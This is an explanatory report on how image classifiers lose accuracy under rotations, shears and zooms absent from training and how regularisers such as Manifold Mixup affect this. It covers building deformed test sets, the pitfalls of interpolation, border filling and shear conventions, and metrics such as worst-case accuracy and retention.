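# Image classifiers under rotations, shears and zooms absent from their training, and the effect of training regularisers

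## Image classifiers, geometric deformations and regularisers

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "vulture". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. They do very well on pictures framed like those examples, but the answer may change when the picture is rotated. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) took a photograph that a network labelled "revolver", rotated it by at most 30 degrees and shifted it by at most about a tenth of its width. The network then labelled it "mousetrap". Similar changes led to a vulture being labelled "orangutan" and a ship "dog", though a person would still recognise all three objects easily.

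Engstrom and colleagues searched for rotations and shifts that would fool the network, so their three pictures show that the failure occurs but not how common it is. The failure still appeared in later tests. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran two widely used pretrained networks on a benchmark that places objects at random angles on new backgrounds. ResNet-50 classified 48.0% of the objects correctly, and ViT-B16, which uses the newer transformer architecture, classified 38.8%. Some of the errors must come from the unfamiliar backgrounds, and separating their effect from that of rotation takes more careful testing.

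### How a classifier works

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, 3,072 numbers in all. The network passes these through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, sums the products, applies a simple non-linear rule (replacing negative sums with zero, for instance) and sends the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one score for each class, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

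The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the numbers they produce for a given picture are its hidden activations, or hidden representation. We can split a network at any of these layers. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, write the network as *f*(*x*) = *f*ₖ(*g*ₖ(*x*)), where *g*ₖ maps the picture *x* to the activations at layer *k* and *f*ₖ maps those activations to the output. Their training method, Manifold Mixup, averages the activations of two pictures at layer *k*.

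Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The training program feeds the network a small batch of labelled pictures and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct labels. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for one picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The program then uses the gradient of the loss to find which direction of change in each weight would lower it, moves each weight a small step that way, and goes on to the next batch. After many passes through the training pictures, it freezes the weights.

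A large network can fit its training pictures almost perfectly and still do poorly on others, so researchers measure its accuracy on test pictures kept out of training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the network classifies correctly, and deformed accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after the pictures are rotated, sheared or rescaled. The loss measures performance on rotated pictures only if the training set contains some. Any tolerance for rotations absent from training must therefore come from the network's design or arise as a by-product of fitting upright pictures.

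### Why shifts are easier than turns

The design does help with shifts. Most image classifiers of the past decade are convolutional networks, whose layers apply small filters, often 3 by 3 grids of weights, at every position in the picture. Cohen and Welling (2016) explain in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that, because the weights are the same everywhere, shifting the picture and then running the layers gives the same result as running the layers and then shifting their output. This property is called translation equivariance. If the network then averages each filter's responses over the whole picture, as many do near the end, the position information is lost and the final scores barely change.

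This property is exact only in theory. Networks usually downsample between layers, keeping about every second position, so a one-pixel shift has a different effect from a two-pixel shift. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel and content that moves past the image border cause further small deviations.

Rotation and changes of size have no such protection. For example, a 3 by 3 filter whose every row is −1, 0, +1 gives a response of 6 on a patch that brightens by one unit per pixel from left to right, because each row contributes 2. The response is the same wherever the patch sits in the picture. Turning the patch by 30 degrees reduces the response to 6 × cos 30°, about 5.2, and a quarter turn reduces it to zero. Enlarging the original patch to twice its width, so that it brightens half as fast, reduces the response to 3. Other filters may well respond to the turned or enlarged patch, but the later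 layers combine filter responses using weights tuned on upright pictures of the usual size.

Measurements partly support this. Engstrom and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and it reached a clean accuracy of 92.6%. Random shifts of up to three pixels lowered this to 88.5%, and random rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered it to 75.4%. The comparison is loose because pixels and degrees have no common scale. Some of the tolerance for shifts also came from the standard training recipe, which crops the images at random. Without the cropping, clean accuracy was 90.3% and shifts lowered it to 82.0%.

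The drop can be far steeper when object size changes. In the *S2P-Net* (2026) experiments, a plain convolutional network trained on rotated but never rescaled pictures scored 99.8% at its training scale and 20.8% when the test pictures were shrunk to 0.6 times that scale.

### Deformation, invariance and regularisers

A geometric deformation changes where the content of an image lies without changing the object's class. This report covers three kinds. Rotation turns the image about its centre. Shear slants it by sliding each row sideways in proportion to its height. Zoom changes its scale, either by enlarging a central crop to full size (zoom-in) or by shrinking the whole image and filling the border, usually with black (zoom-out). Deformation strength is the size of the change, such as the largest angle or the zoom factor.

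Any test needs to limit deformations to a range within which a person would not change the label. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a 20-degree rotation, but after a 180-degree rotation it is a 9, and a classifier that still labelled it 6 would be wrong.

A model is invariant if its output stays the same when its input is deformed. Lindner and colleagues express this as *f*(*g*·*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every picture *x* and every deformation *g* in a chosen set. Invariance is stricter than high accuracy on deformed pictures, because it must hold in every case, whereas accuracy is an average. However, an invariant classifier can still be wrong, as it would be if it answered "dog" to every picture.

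The most common way to push a network towards invariance is data augmentation, which randomly alters training images while keeping their labels. A program might flip each photograph, crop it or turn it by a few degrees before the network receives it. The method is simple and often effective, but according to the geometric deep learning course at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU, 2021), it does not guarantee invariance, and the network uses part of its capacity to learn the invariance.

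A deformation counts as unseen only if no training image had it, through augmentation or otherwise. Strength matters too. If training included rotations of up to 15 degrees, a 40-degree rotation is still unseen, but a 10-degree rotation is not. Judging a claim of robustness to "novel" rotations therefore requires knowing which augmentations were used in training.

A regulariser is a change to training meant to improve performance on new data rather than the fit to the training data. Weight decay, one of the oldest, keeps the weights small by adding a penalty to the loss that grows with their size. Schmidt-Thieme, in *Deep Learning*, writes this penalty as λΩ(θ), where θ is the network's parameters and λ sets the penalty's strength. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero at each training step, so that the finished network behaves somewhat like an average of many smaller ones.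 Course notes from Duke University call the theoretical case for dropout dubious but grant that it works in many situations.

Dropout does not help every network. When Verma and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the test error was 4.96% with no added regulariser and 5.09% with dropout, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. A regulariser is meant to improve performance on new pictures, but researchers have to test whether it does in each case.

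Textbooks often count augmentation as a regulariser, but augmentation with rotations trains the classifier on deformed pictures, while weight decay, dropout and averaging two pictures' activations do not. This matters because any gain the other methods bring on rotated images has to be indirect. Verma and colleagues argue that better hidden representations should carry over to a wider variety of deformations, which is plausible, but nothing in the loss enforces it.

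### Two questions, and where they arise

The two questions here are how much accuracy a classifier loses when test images are rotated, sheared or zoomed, and whether a regulariser can recover some of it without the deformation appearing in training. The second matters in practice mainly because engineers cannot always know the deformation in advance and retrain. When they can, augmentation is the obvious remedy, and Lindner and colleagues, who propose a method that avoids retraining, accept that it can be preferable. But they point to microscopy, aerial imagery and document analysis, where nobody can assume that images will be upright like those in training.

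Ordinary phones produce turned pictures as well. Many store portrait photographs sideways and add a tag that tells viewing software how to turn them. Shi and Gong (2026), in *Which Way Is Up?*, found that 40 of the 155 pictures that display as portrait in one archive of a public photograph collection were stored this way. They also found that the official loading code of four out of five models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs ignored the tag. When three photographs out of twelve were sideways, every model estimated the camera positions less accurately, with losses between 0.03 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. These models are not classifiers and the turns were full quarter turns, so the figures do not transfer to classifiers, but a sideways picture can reach a classifier unnoticed in the same way.

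In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) built networks that distinguished melanoma from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists did. They then applied rotations, horizontal flips, and brightness and contrast adjustments to the test photographs. Across their test sets, these changes produced wrong predictions for between 6.5% and 22% of lesions. The networks also gave conflicting predictions for 24 of 79 lesions when shown repeated photographs of the same lesion taken in the same setting. The median shift in the predicted probability of melanoma was only 0.014, but clinics act on a threshold, so a small shift can change the decision. Standard training for such networks includes rotated images, so the result is better evidence that augmentation does not make classifiers fully invariant than that unseen rotations cause errors.

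There is less evidence on camera distance. *Deep Learning Approaches for the Classification of Keloid Images* tested a skin-lesion classifier on three clinical photographs, each as taken and zoomed in. Zooming in corrected the classifier's error on the second photograph but caused an error on the third. Three photographs are weak evidence, but they show that zooming in does not always help.

According to *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing* (2026), one recent licence-plate reader is 99.2% accurate on both the tilted and the rotated plates of a standard benchmark. Its accuracy falls to 90.4% on the benchmark's most adverse subset, which combines awkward viewpoints with poor image quality. Reading plates is a narrow task, however, and a general classifier has to handle far more variety.

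### The image sets

Much of the research on regularisers and deformations uses a few public collections of labelled photographs. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky describes the two smallest, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which he built with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, among them maple, otter and streetcar, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. ImageNet is the large collection used to train most pretrained classifiers, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version with fewer classes and smaller pictures.

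| Image set | Picture size (pixels) | Classes | Training images | Images for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | varies; often resized to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 |

For the last two sets, researchers normally report accuracy on the validation images, because the organisers did not publish labels for the official test images.

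Accuracies on different datasets are not directly comparable. With ordinary training, the same 18-layer network of Verma and colleagues correctly classified 76.0% of undeformed test images from CIFAR-100 and 55.5% from Tiny-ImageNet. An accuracy of 50% on deformed images would therefore be a drop of 26 points on CIFAR-100 but only 5.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. Image size also affects the comparison. A CIFAR image has only 1,024 pixels, so a zoom-out that halves its width and height leaves the whole scene on 256 pixels, whereas an ImageNet photograph at its usual size would keep more than 12,000.

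## How to build a deformed test set

A deformed test set is an ordinary test set in which a program has rotated, sheared or rescaled every picture and kept its label. With an image library, this usually takes only a few lines of code. But two test sets with "rotations of up to 20 degrees" can contain quite different pictures, because programs differ in how they choose the angles, compute colours that fall between pixels and fill the corners that rotation empties. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, these details affect a good part of the image.

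### Family, range and sampling rule

The simplest design applies one kind of deformation at a time, so that a drop in accuracy can be attributed to rotation, for example, rather than a change of scale. Verma and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100, and *PatchUp* (Faramarzi, Amini and colleagues, 2020) later tested another regulariser on CIFAR-100 images with random rotations, shears and rescalings.

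Real photographs often combine deformations. Schmidt and Stober (2025), in *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment*, study classifiers that identify species of insects and birds, which appear in photographs at any angle and distance. They rotated their moth test photographs to 17 angles, including zero, at each of three scales, making 51 versions of each. Testing on all 51 gives the accuracy at each combination of angle and scale, but it takes 51 times as much computing as testing on one version.

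Drawing one random strength for each picture is cheaper. The usual rule draws an angle uniformly between −θ and θ, and it produces milder pictures than the label of the test suggests. In a set of "rotations up to 40 degrees", half the pictures turn by less than 20 degrees. The accuracy on that set, A(40), is therefore an average of two numbers:

A(40) = ½ A(20) + ½ B,

where A(20) is the accuracy on rotations up to 20 degrees and B is the accuracy on rotations between 20 and 40. The ordinarily trained network of Verma and colleagues scored 53.0% and 33.8% on the two sets, which puts B at only about 14.7%. Anyone who reports nested ranges should expect readers to overlook this, and separate bands (0 to 20, 20 to 40) avoid the problem.

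Random draws also make the scores depend partly on chance. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tested systems that look for missing or misplaced parts in photographs of products. They randomly assigned each test photograph one of seven conditions with equal probability: no change, three reductions in brightness or three zoom-outs. They repeated the assignment 100 times, used the same 100 assignments for every system and reported the mean. For a test set of 10,000 pictures, a single draw is usually enough, provided that every model receives the same deformed pictures. The easiest way to ensure this is to deform the set once and save the files.

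### Mapping output pixels back to the input

All three deformations are affine maps. The textbook chapter *Image Data Augmentation* writes such a map as **p**′ = *A***p** + **t**, where **p** is a position in the picture, *A* is a 2 by 2 matrix and **t** is a shift. To keep the centre **c** of the picture in place, a program subtracts **c**, multiplies by *A* and adds **c** back:

**p**′ = *A*(**p** − **c**) + **c**.

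If we number the columns and rows of a CIFAR picture from 0 to 31, its centre is at column 15.5 and row 15.5. Let *x* be the distance to the right of the centre and *y* the distance below it. In the matrices below, a semicolon separates the two rows.

| Deformation | Matrix *A* | Inverse of *A* |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by angle *t* (clockwise) | [cos *t*, −sin *t*; sin *t*, cos *t*] | [cos *t*, sin *t*; −sin *t*, cos *t*] |
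| Shear by angle *s* | [1, tan *s*; 0, 1] | [1, −tan *s*; 0, 1] |
| Zoom by factor *m* | [*m*, 0; 0, *m*] | [1/*m*, 0; 0, 1/*m*] |

The program uses the inverse of *A*. For every output pixel **q**, it computes the input position *A*⁻¹(**q** − **c**) + **c** and reads the colour there. Moving each input pixel forward to its new place would leave holes in an enlarged picture, because there would be fewer input pixels than places to fill.

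Take a clockwise rotation of 20 degrees and the output pixel at column 25, row 5. That pixel lies 9.5 to the right of the centre and 10.5 above it, so *x* = 9.5 and *y* = −10.5. With cos 20° = 0.940 and sin 20° = 0.342, the inverse matrix gives

*x* = 0.940 × 9.5 + 0.342 × (−10.5) = 5.34,
*y* = −0.342 × 9.5 + 0.940 × (−10.5) = −13.12.

Adding the centre back gives column 20.84 and row 2.38 of the original picture. The same calculation for the output's top left pixel gives column −4.37, which is outside the picture, so the program must fill in a colour for that pixel.

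A program that uses *A* where it should use *A*⁻¹ applies the inverse deformation. This does no harm for rotations and shears if the range is symmetric about zero, but for zooms it swaps enlarging and shrinking.

The centre is easy to get wrong too. An image deformation module by the developer ncullen93 (2017) for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, puts the centre of a 32-pixel picture at 16.5 instead of 15.5, so a rotation of 40 degrees also shifts the picture by nearly one pixel. Classifiers usually cope with such a shift, but it is still an unintended second deformation.

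When a test combines deformations, the program should multiply the matrices together and resample the picture once, as Schmidt and Stober do, because each extra resampling adds error. The order of multiplication matters, since rotating a picture before shearing it gives a different result from shearing it first.

### Interpolation and resolution

The position in the example, column 20.84 and row 2.38, falls between four pixels. Nearest-neighbour sampling copies the closest one, at column 21 and row 2. Bilinear sampling averages all four, with more weight on the closer ones. Here the weights are 51% for the closest pixel, 32% for the one below it, and 10% and 6%, respectively, for their neighbours to the left.

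Both rules damage the picture. Nearest-neighbour sampling keeps colours sharp but makes edges jagged, and it repeats or drops whole columns. Enlarging the central 60% of a CIFAR picture to full size this way fills the 32 output columns from only 20 input columns, 12 of which appear twice. Shrinking the picture to 1/1.4 of its width keeps only 22 of the 32 columns. Bilinear sampling avoids the jagged edges but blurs fine texture. Convolutional filters respond to edges and texture, so a classifier may lose accuracy from the sampling alone.

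PyTorch's *RandomAffine* and the corresponding function in MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning library, default to nearest-neighbour interpolation, while Tensorpack, an older training toolkit, defaults to bilinear. A tester can estimate how much the choice matters by building the set both ways and scoring the same model on each. Rotations of exactly 90 degrees give a further check. They move every pixel of a square picture onto another pixel, so they need no interpolation and leave no empty corners.

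How much a deformation degrades an image depends on the image's original resolution. Efe and Temizel deform their test photographs at full resolution, before any system resizes them. The same approach works for ImageNet, where many originals are larger than the 224 by 224 pixels that a network receives. The central half of a photograph 448 pixels wide is still 224 pixels across, so an object enlarged from it stays as sharp as any other. CIFAR images have no extra pixels, so zooming in makes the object both larger and blurrier, and the resulting accuracy reflects both changes together.

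### Filling the border

Any rotation other than a quarter, half or full turn leaves empty corners. Their area follows from a short calculation. Take a square frame with sides of length 1 and lay over it a copy turned by an angle *t* between 0 and 90 degrees. The copy leaves a right-angled triangle uncovered in each corner of the frame. If the longest side of that triangle is *h*, the other two are *h* cos *t* and *h* sin *t*. The four triangles are identical, and every side of the frame consists of one shorter leg, one longer leg and a stretch of length *h* in between. Hence *h*(1 + sin *t* + cos *t*) = 1. Subtracting the four triangles, each with area ½*h*² sin *t* cos *t*, from the frame gives

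filled share = 2 / (1 + sin *t* + cos *t*).

Rotating a picture by 20 degrees leaves 12.3% of the frame empty, or 126 of a CIFAR picture's 1,024 pixels. At 40 degrees about 17% is empty. The empty area peaks at 45 degrees and then shrinks, to about 7% at 80 degrees. The picture loses an equal area of its content, because its corners turn out of the frame.

The area that a deformation leaves empty has to be filled, as the documentation of *Affine*, a function in the image augmentation library Albumentations, notes. PyTorch and MindSpore fill it with zeros (black). Tensorpack repeats the outermost pixels, and other programs reflect the picture at its edge. Black triangles may be unlike anything in the training pictures, so part of the loss on a rotated set could come from them and not from the rotation. Repeated pixels continue a plain background almost invisibly but turn grass or brickwork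 into streaks. Reflection looks the most natural at the corners, but around a shrunken picture it can place mirrored pieces of the object next to the real one.

Most training programs subtract the average colour of the training set from every picture. Filling the borders with zeros makes them black only if the program deforms the pictures before this subtraction. After the subtraction, zero represents the average colour, usually a brownish grey.

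One way to isolate the effect of the border is to paint the black triangles that rotation leaves onto upright pictures and test the classifier on those as well. Schmidt and Stober instead black out everything outside a circle in all their pictures, so that the border looks the same at every angle. But a circle that just touches the edges of the frame leaves 21.5% of it black, which is more than any rotation does.

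### The recipe of Verma and colleagues

Tests of regularisers on deformed pictures have a common reference in the recipe that Verma and colleagues used for Manifold Mixup. They trained 34-layer networks on the normal CIFAR-100 training pictures and scored them on 17 deformed versions of the test set:

- For rotation, the program draws an angle for each picture uniformly from ±20, ±40, ±60 or ±80 degrees.
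- For shear, it draws an angle in the same way from ±28.6, ±57.3, ±114.6, ±143.2 or ±171.9 degrees.
- For zoom-in, it takes a box at the centre with 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the picture's height and width and enlarges it to full size.
- For zoom-out, it takes a box with 120%, 140%, 160% or 180% of the height and width, black beyond the picture's edge, and shrinks it to full size.

Rotation and shear vary from picture to picture, but every picture in a zoom set is scaled by the same factor. The zoom percentages refer to the side of the box, so the area changes by a larger percentage than the side.

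| Setting | Width of the original picture's visible part (pixels) | Share of the original kept | Share of the frame filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom-in 80% | 25.6 | 64% | 100% |
| Zoom-in 60% | 19.2 | 36% | 100% |
| Zoom-in 40% | 12.8 | 16% | 100% |
| Zoom-in 20% | 6.4 | 4% | 100% |
| Zoom-out 120% | 32, shrunk to 26.7 | 100% | 69% |
| Zoom-out 140% | 32, shrunk to 22.9 | 100% | 51% |
| Zoom-out 160% | 32, shrunk to 20.0 | 100% | 39% |
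| Zoom-out 180% | 32, shrunk to 17.8 | 100% | 31% |

Even the weakest zoom-out is strong compared with those in some other work. Efe and Temizel shrink their photographs by at most 15%, which leaves 72% of the frame filled.

Verma and colleagues specify black for the border of shrunken images, but they don't specify an interpolation rule or a fill for the corners of rotated and sheared images. Someone who follows their description with a different library may therefore get somewhat different accuracies, which could explain a difference of a percentage point or two between a repeat test and the original.

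### Which way "scale 0.6" goes

In the recipe above, a rescale of 60% enlarges the centre of the picture by a factor of 1.67. In the S2P-Net experiments, the same number had the opposite effect, and objects shrank to 0.6 times their training size. The module by ncullen93 follows the same convention as Verma and colleagues, in which a zoom value below 1 enlarges and a value above 1 shrinks. People who think of the object's size expect the reverse, but the convention is natural for a program that maps output positions back to the input. With a zoom value of 0.6, an output pixel at distance *d* from the centre takes its colour from the input at distance 0.6*d*.

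The amount of zoom can be ambiguous even when the direction is clear. Schmidt and Stober describe their scale of 1.25 as a 25% zoom-out, which could mean dividing the width by 1.25, leaving 80% of it, or taking 25% off, leaving 75%. Stating that "the picture fills 80% of the frame's width" makes both the direction and the amount clear.

Software can also introduce errors. In ncullen93's module, the class that combines several deformations passes the zoom range to the routine that shifts pictures. Asking for zooms between 0.7 and 1.0 therefore produces shifts of up to 70% of the height and up to the full width. The separate zoom routine works, but it draws the vertical and horizontal factors independently, so zooms drawn from a range also change the object's proportions. Printing twenty deformed pictures next to their originals takes a minute and is enough to reveal both problems.

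### Shear angles past 90 degrees

The shear ranges of Verma and colleagues, 28.6, 57.3, 114.6, 143.2 and 171.9 degrees, are 0.5, 1, 2, 2.5 and 3 in radians. They were evidently chosen as round numbers in radians and converted to degrees for publication. These ranges are a problem because a shear does not keep growing with its angle.

In the usual definition, a shear by angle *s* slides each row sideways by tan *s* pixels for every pixel between it and the centre. The tangent grows without limit as *s* approaches 90 degrees, is negative just past 90, and rises back to zero at 180. A shear of 171.9 degrees is therefore the same as one of 8.1 degrees in the opposite direction, which is hardly visible.

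Ncullen93's module, whose shear range is in radians, uses a different matrix, [1, −sin *s*; 0, cos *s*], to map output positions to input positions. The first coordinate runs down the picture, so the matrix slides columns up and down, whereas the usual definition slides rows sideways. It also stretches the picture horizontally by 1/cos *s*. Past 90 degrees the cosine is negative, so the picture is mirrored.

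| Angle (degrees) | Angle (radians) | Slide per pixel, usual definition (tan *s*) | Slide per pixel, ncullen93 (sin *s*) | Share of the width shown, ncullen93 (cos *s*; negative means mirrored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 57.3 | 1 | 1.56 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 114.6 | 2 | −2.19 | 0.91 | −0.42 |
| 143.2 | 2.5 | −0.75 | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| 171.9 | 3 | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.99 |

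The two shear definitions produce different test images even at angles well below 90 degrees. At 57.3 degrees, the usual shear leaves 39% of the frame empty, while ncullen93's leaves 21% empty and pushes nearly half of the picture's width out of view.

Only the matching conventions link this module to the experiments of Verma and colleagues, who report the angles without a matrix and do not mention the deformation test on the front page of their code repository. Their accuracies show that the shear weakens again at large angles. For their ordinarily trained network, the arithmetic for nested ranges gives an accuracy of about 3% for shears between 57.3 and 114.6 degrees but roughly 47% for shears between 143.2 and 171.9 degrees. Either definition could produce that recovery. The usual one nearly restores the original picture, and ncullen93's gives nearly its mirror image, which is similar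 to the training pictures of any network trained with horizontal flips.

The two widest shear sets therefore mix mild, extreme and then milder deformations, so a plot of accuracy against the labels of all five sets cannot be interpreted sensibly. A new test should keep shear angles well below 90 degrees and report the slide per pixel along with the angle.

Users can also confuse units. Pywick, another PyTorch toolkit, has a nearly identical module whose shear range is in degrees. If a user enters 0.5, intending radians, the images barely change. Entering 28.6, intended as degrees, in the module that expects radians spreads the angles over more than four full turns in each direction, producing a mix of mild, extreme and mirrored shears. MindSpore accepts shear angles anywhere from −180 to 180 degrees, so users get no warning from its limits either.

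### When the label stops being true

Whether a deformed picture keeps its label depends on the task as much as on the deformation. A familiar example is a 6, which becomes a 9 when turned upside down. Verma and colleagues built another in a side experiment with computer-drawn pictures. In one version of the task, the label was the direction in which the figure leaned. Test pictures at −30 to −10 degrees belonged to one class and those at 10 to 30 degrees to the other, so turning a picture from −20 to 20 degrees changes its label. In another version, the classifier had to tell a 1 from a 7, and the same turn does not change the label.

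The range of rotations to test also depends on where the pictures come from. *Image Data Augmentation* recommends large rotations for satellite and microscope images, which have no "up", and warns against them for street scenes. That advice is about training, but it applies to testing too. A street photograph rotated by 80 degrees may still show a bus, but a low score on such pictures is little evidence of how the classifier will perform with a camera that never tilts that far.

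When a crop destroys a label, the damage is harder to notice because the picture still looks normal. Efe and Temizel zoom out but never in, since cutting off a part at the edge could make a correct product look defective. In the 20% zoom-in of Verma and colleagues, about 41 of the original 1,024 pixels fill the whole frame. Few people could tell an otter from a beaver in such a patch. The networks scored around 2%, where guessing gives 1%, so differences between training methods at that strength are noise.

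As a safeguard, the tester can ask a few people to name the object in a sample of pictures at each of the strongest settings. If they fail at a setting, the tester should drop that setting or report the human score beside the network's.

### Checking that a deformation is unseen

A claim that deformations are unseen needs a list of every operation applied to the training images, with its range. Verma and colleagues call their deformations unseen but do not give this list when they describe the training, so readers have to infer it from the conventions of the time.

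The usual training recipe for CIFAR pads each picture with four black pixels on every side, cuts out a random 32 by 32 window and flips half of the pictures horizontally. This exposes a network to shifts and thin black strips along the edges, but not to rotation, shear or changes of scale. The usual recipe for ImageNet cuts out a random window with between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area and resizes it to a fixed size. A zoom-in that keeps 60% of the width and height keeps 36% of the area, which is well inside that range. Most ImageNet classifiers have therefore been trained on such zoom-ins, but not on zoom-outs with a border.

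Automatic augmentation policies, which pick random operations for each training picture, overlap with these tests more directly. *TrivialAugment* (2021) includes rotations of up to 30 degrees and shears with a factor of up to 0.3, or about 17 degrees. Its wide version raises these limits to 135 degrees and 0.99. The narrow version covers all the rotations in a test set that goes up to 20 degrees, and three quarters of those in a set that goes up to 40 degrees. The wide version covers every rotation in the recipe of Verma and colleagues.

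The cleanest check is to train the model twice, with and without the overlapping operations. Efe and Temizel did this for their product inspection system. They trained the full version with zoom-outs and brightness changes over the same ranges as the test. For the other version they removed only the zoom-outs and a group of operations that alter brightness, contrast, tone or sharpness. They scored each by AUROC, the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen defective product as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one; guessing scores 50%. The full version scored 94.9% on unaltered photographs and 94.1% on the deformed mixture, and the version without overlap scored 93.2% and 92.5%. The overlapping augmentation raised both scores by more than 1.5 points, but the drop was about as small without it (0.7 points) as with it (0.8). Efe and Temizel rest their claim of robustness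 on the version without overlap, but they concede that other augmentations they kept, such as blur and noise, may have helped.

Without such a pair of runs, a reader has to compare the ranges, so the paper must give them. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests ImageNet classifiers on the same set of cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled photographs, but the main paper leaves the angles and factors to a supplement. Its regulariser also deforms pictures during training, with horizontal flips as the worked example. Whether the test rotations are unseen therefore depends on which other deformations the training used, and at what strengths.

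Pretraining makes it harder to establish that a deformation is unseen. Efe and Temizel started from weights that another group had trained on a very large image collection, and Schmidt and Stober started from an ImageNet network. Removing an augmentation from fine-tuning does not remove what the network learned in pretraining from cropped images or from photographs that were already tilted or distant. Unless the tester also has the pretraining recipe, "unseen" can only mean unseen during fine-tuning.

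## How to measure robustness and compare two training methods

Researchers summarise a classifier's predictions on a deformed test set in one or a few numbers. Two reasonable metrics can rank the same pair of training methods in opposite orders, so it matters what each one measures.

| Measure | How to compute it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deformed accuracy over a range | Share of correct answers when each picture gets a random strength within the range | How many pictures will the classifier get right if strengths vary like this? |
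| Accuracy curve | Accuracy at each strength separately | At what strength does the classifier start to fail? |
| Worst-case accuracy | Share of pictures classified correctly under every deformation tried | How many pictures are safe whatever the deformation? |
| Retention | Deformed accuracy divided by clean accuracy | How much of its clean accuracy does the classifier keep? |
| Effective robustness | Deformed accuracy minus the deformed accuracy expected of ordinary networks with the same clean accuracy | Did the method do more than raise accuracy in general? |

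### Range averages and accuracy curves

Write *a*(*t*) for the accuracy when a program turns every test picture by exactly *t* degrees. If the program instead draws each angle uniformly between −θ and θ, the expected score is the average of *a*(*t*) over the range:

A(θ) = (1/2θ) ∫ *a*(*t*) d*t*, integrated from −θ to θ.

This average suits someone whose camera tilts at random within the range. It gives little idea of where a classifier fails, because so many of the pictures are nearly upright. The two networks in this invented example would both score 40% on rotations of up to 40 degrees:

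| Angle, in either direction | Network P (invented) | Network Q (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 degrees | 76% | 52% |
| 10 to 20 degrees | 52% | 44% |
| 20 to 30 degrees | 24% | 36% |
| 30 to 40 degrees | 8% | 28% |
| Average | 40% | 40% |

Only the curve shows that P is better for a hand-held camera that rarely tilts more than 10 degrees, and Q for one mounted at 35 degrees. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) uses the cleaner design, with a separate test at each angle and no rotated images in training or validation.

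For nested ranges, the earlier calculation of the outer band's accuracy extends to any two angles θ₁ and θ₂:

B = (θ₂A(θ₂) − θ₁A(θ₁)) / (θ₂ − θ₁).

With ranges of 20 and 40 degrees, any error in A(40) counts twice, so scoring the band directly is more precise.

A curve's axis also needs to run from weaker to stronger transformations. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026) tested classifiers of point clouds, which are sets of points sampled from the surface of a 3D object. They excluded rotations by the same angle about all three axes from their statistics, because the total rotation is largest when that angle is near 90 degrees and then shrinks.

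### Worst-case accuracy

Suppose a tester tries every deformation *g* in a finite grid *G* on each of *n* pictures. Worst-case accuracy counts a picture only if the classifier is right every time:

W = (1/*n*) Σᵢ min over *g* in *G* of 1[*f*(*g*·*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ],

where the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Engstrom and colleagues used a grid of 31 angles and 25 shifts, so each picture needed 775 predictions. Their cheaper alternative, worst-of-*k*, draws *k* deformations at random for each picture and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst.

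The two versions can give very different results. Let *q*ᵢ be the share of the grid on which the classifier gets picture *i* wrong. The average accuracy is the mean of 1 − *q*ᵢ, worst-of-*k* accuracy is on average the mean of (1 − *q*ᵢ)ᵏ, and grid accuracy is the share of pictures with *q*ᵢ = 0. If a classifier failed on 5% of the grid for every picture, its average accuracy would be 95%, its worst-of-10 accuracy about 60% and its grid accuracy 0%. A worst-case figure therefore can't be interpreted without the grid or the value of *k*.

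A test that rotates pictures by up to 30 degrees can also take some of them more than 30 degrees from upright, because they may already be tilted. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, point out that nobody knows where a given test picture already lies within the set of its natural variations. A photograph already tilted by 10 degrees, for example, can end up at 40. The measured worst case is therefore somewhat harsher than the worst case over rotations within 30 degrees of upright.

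### Retention

Retention is the accuracy at strength *s* divided by the clean accuracy, R(*s*) = *a*(*s*)/*a*(0), where strength 0 means no deformation. It allows comparison between networks with different clean accuracies. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, used it to compare 20 pretrained ImageNet classifiers on pictures of decreasing scale. Kirupakaran summarised the results with the characteristic scale, the smallest scale at which a classifier keeps a chosen share of its clean accuracy, so a smaller value means higher tolerance.

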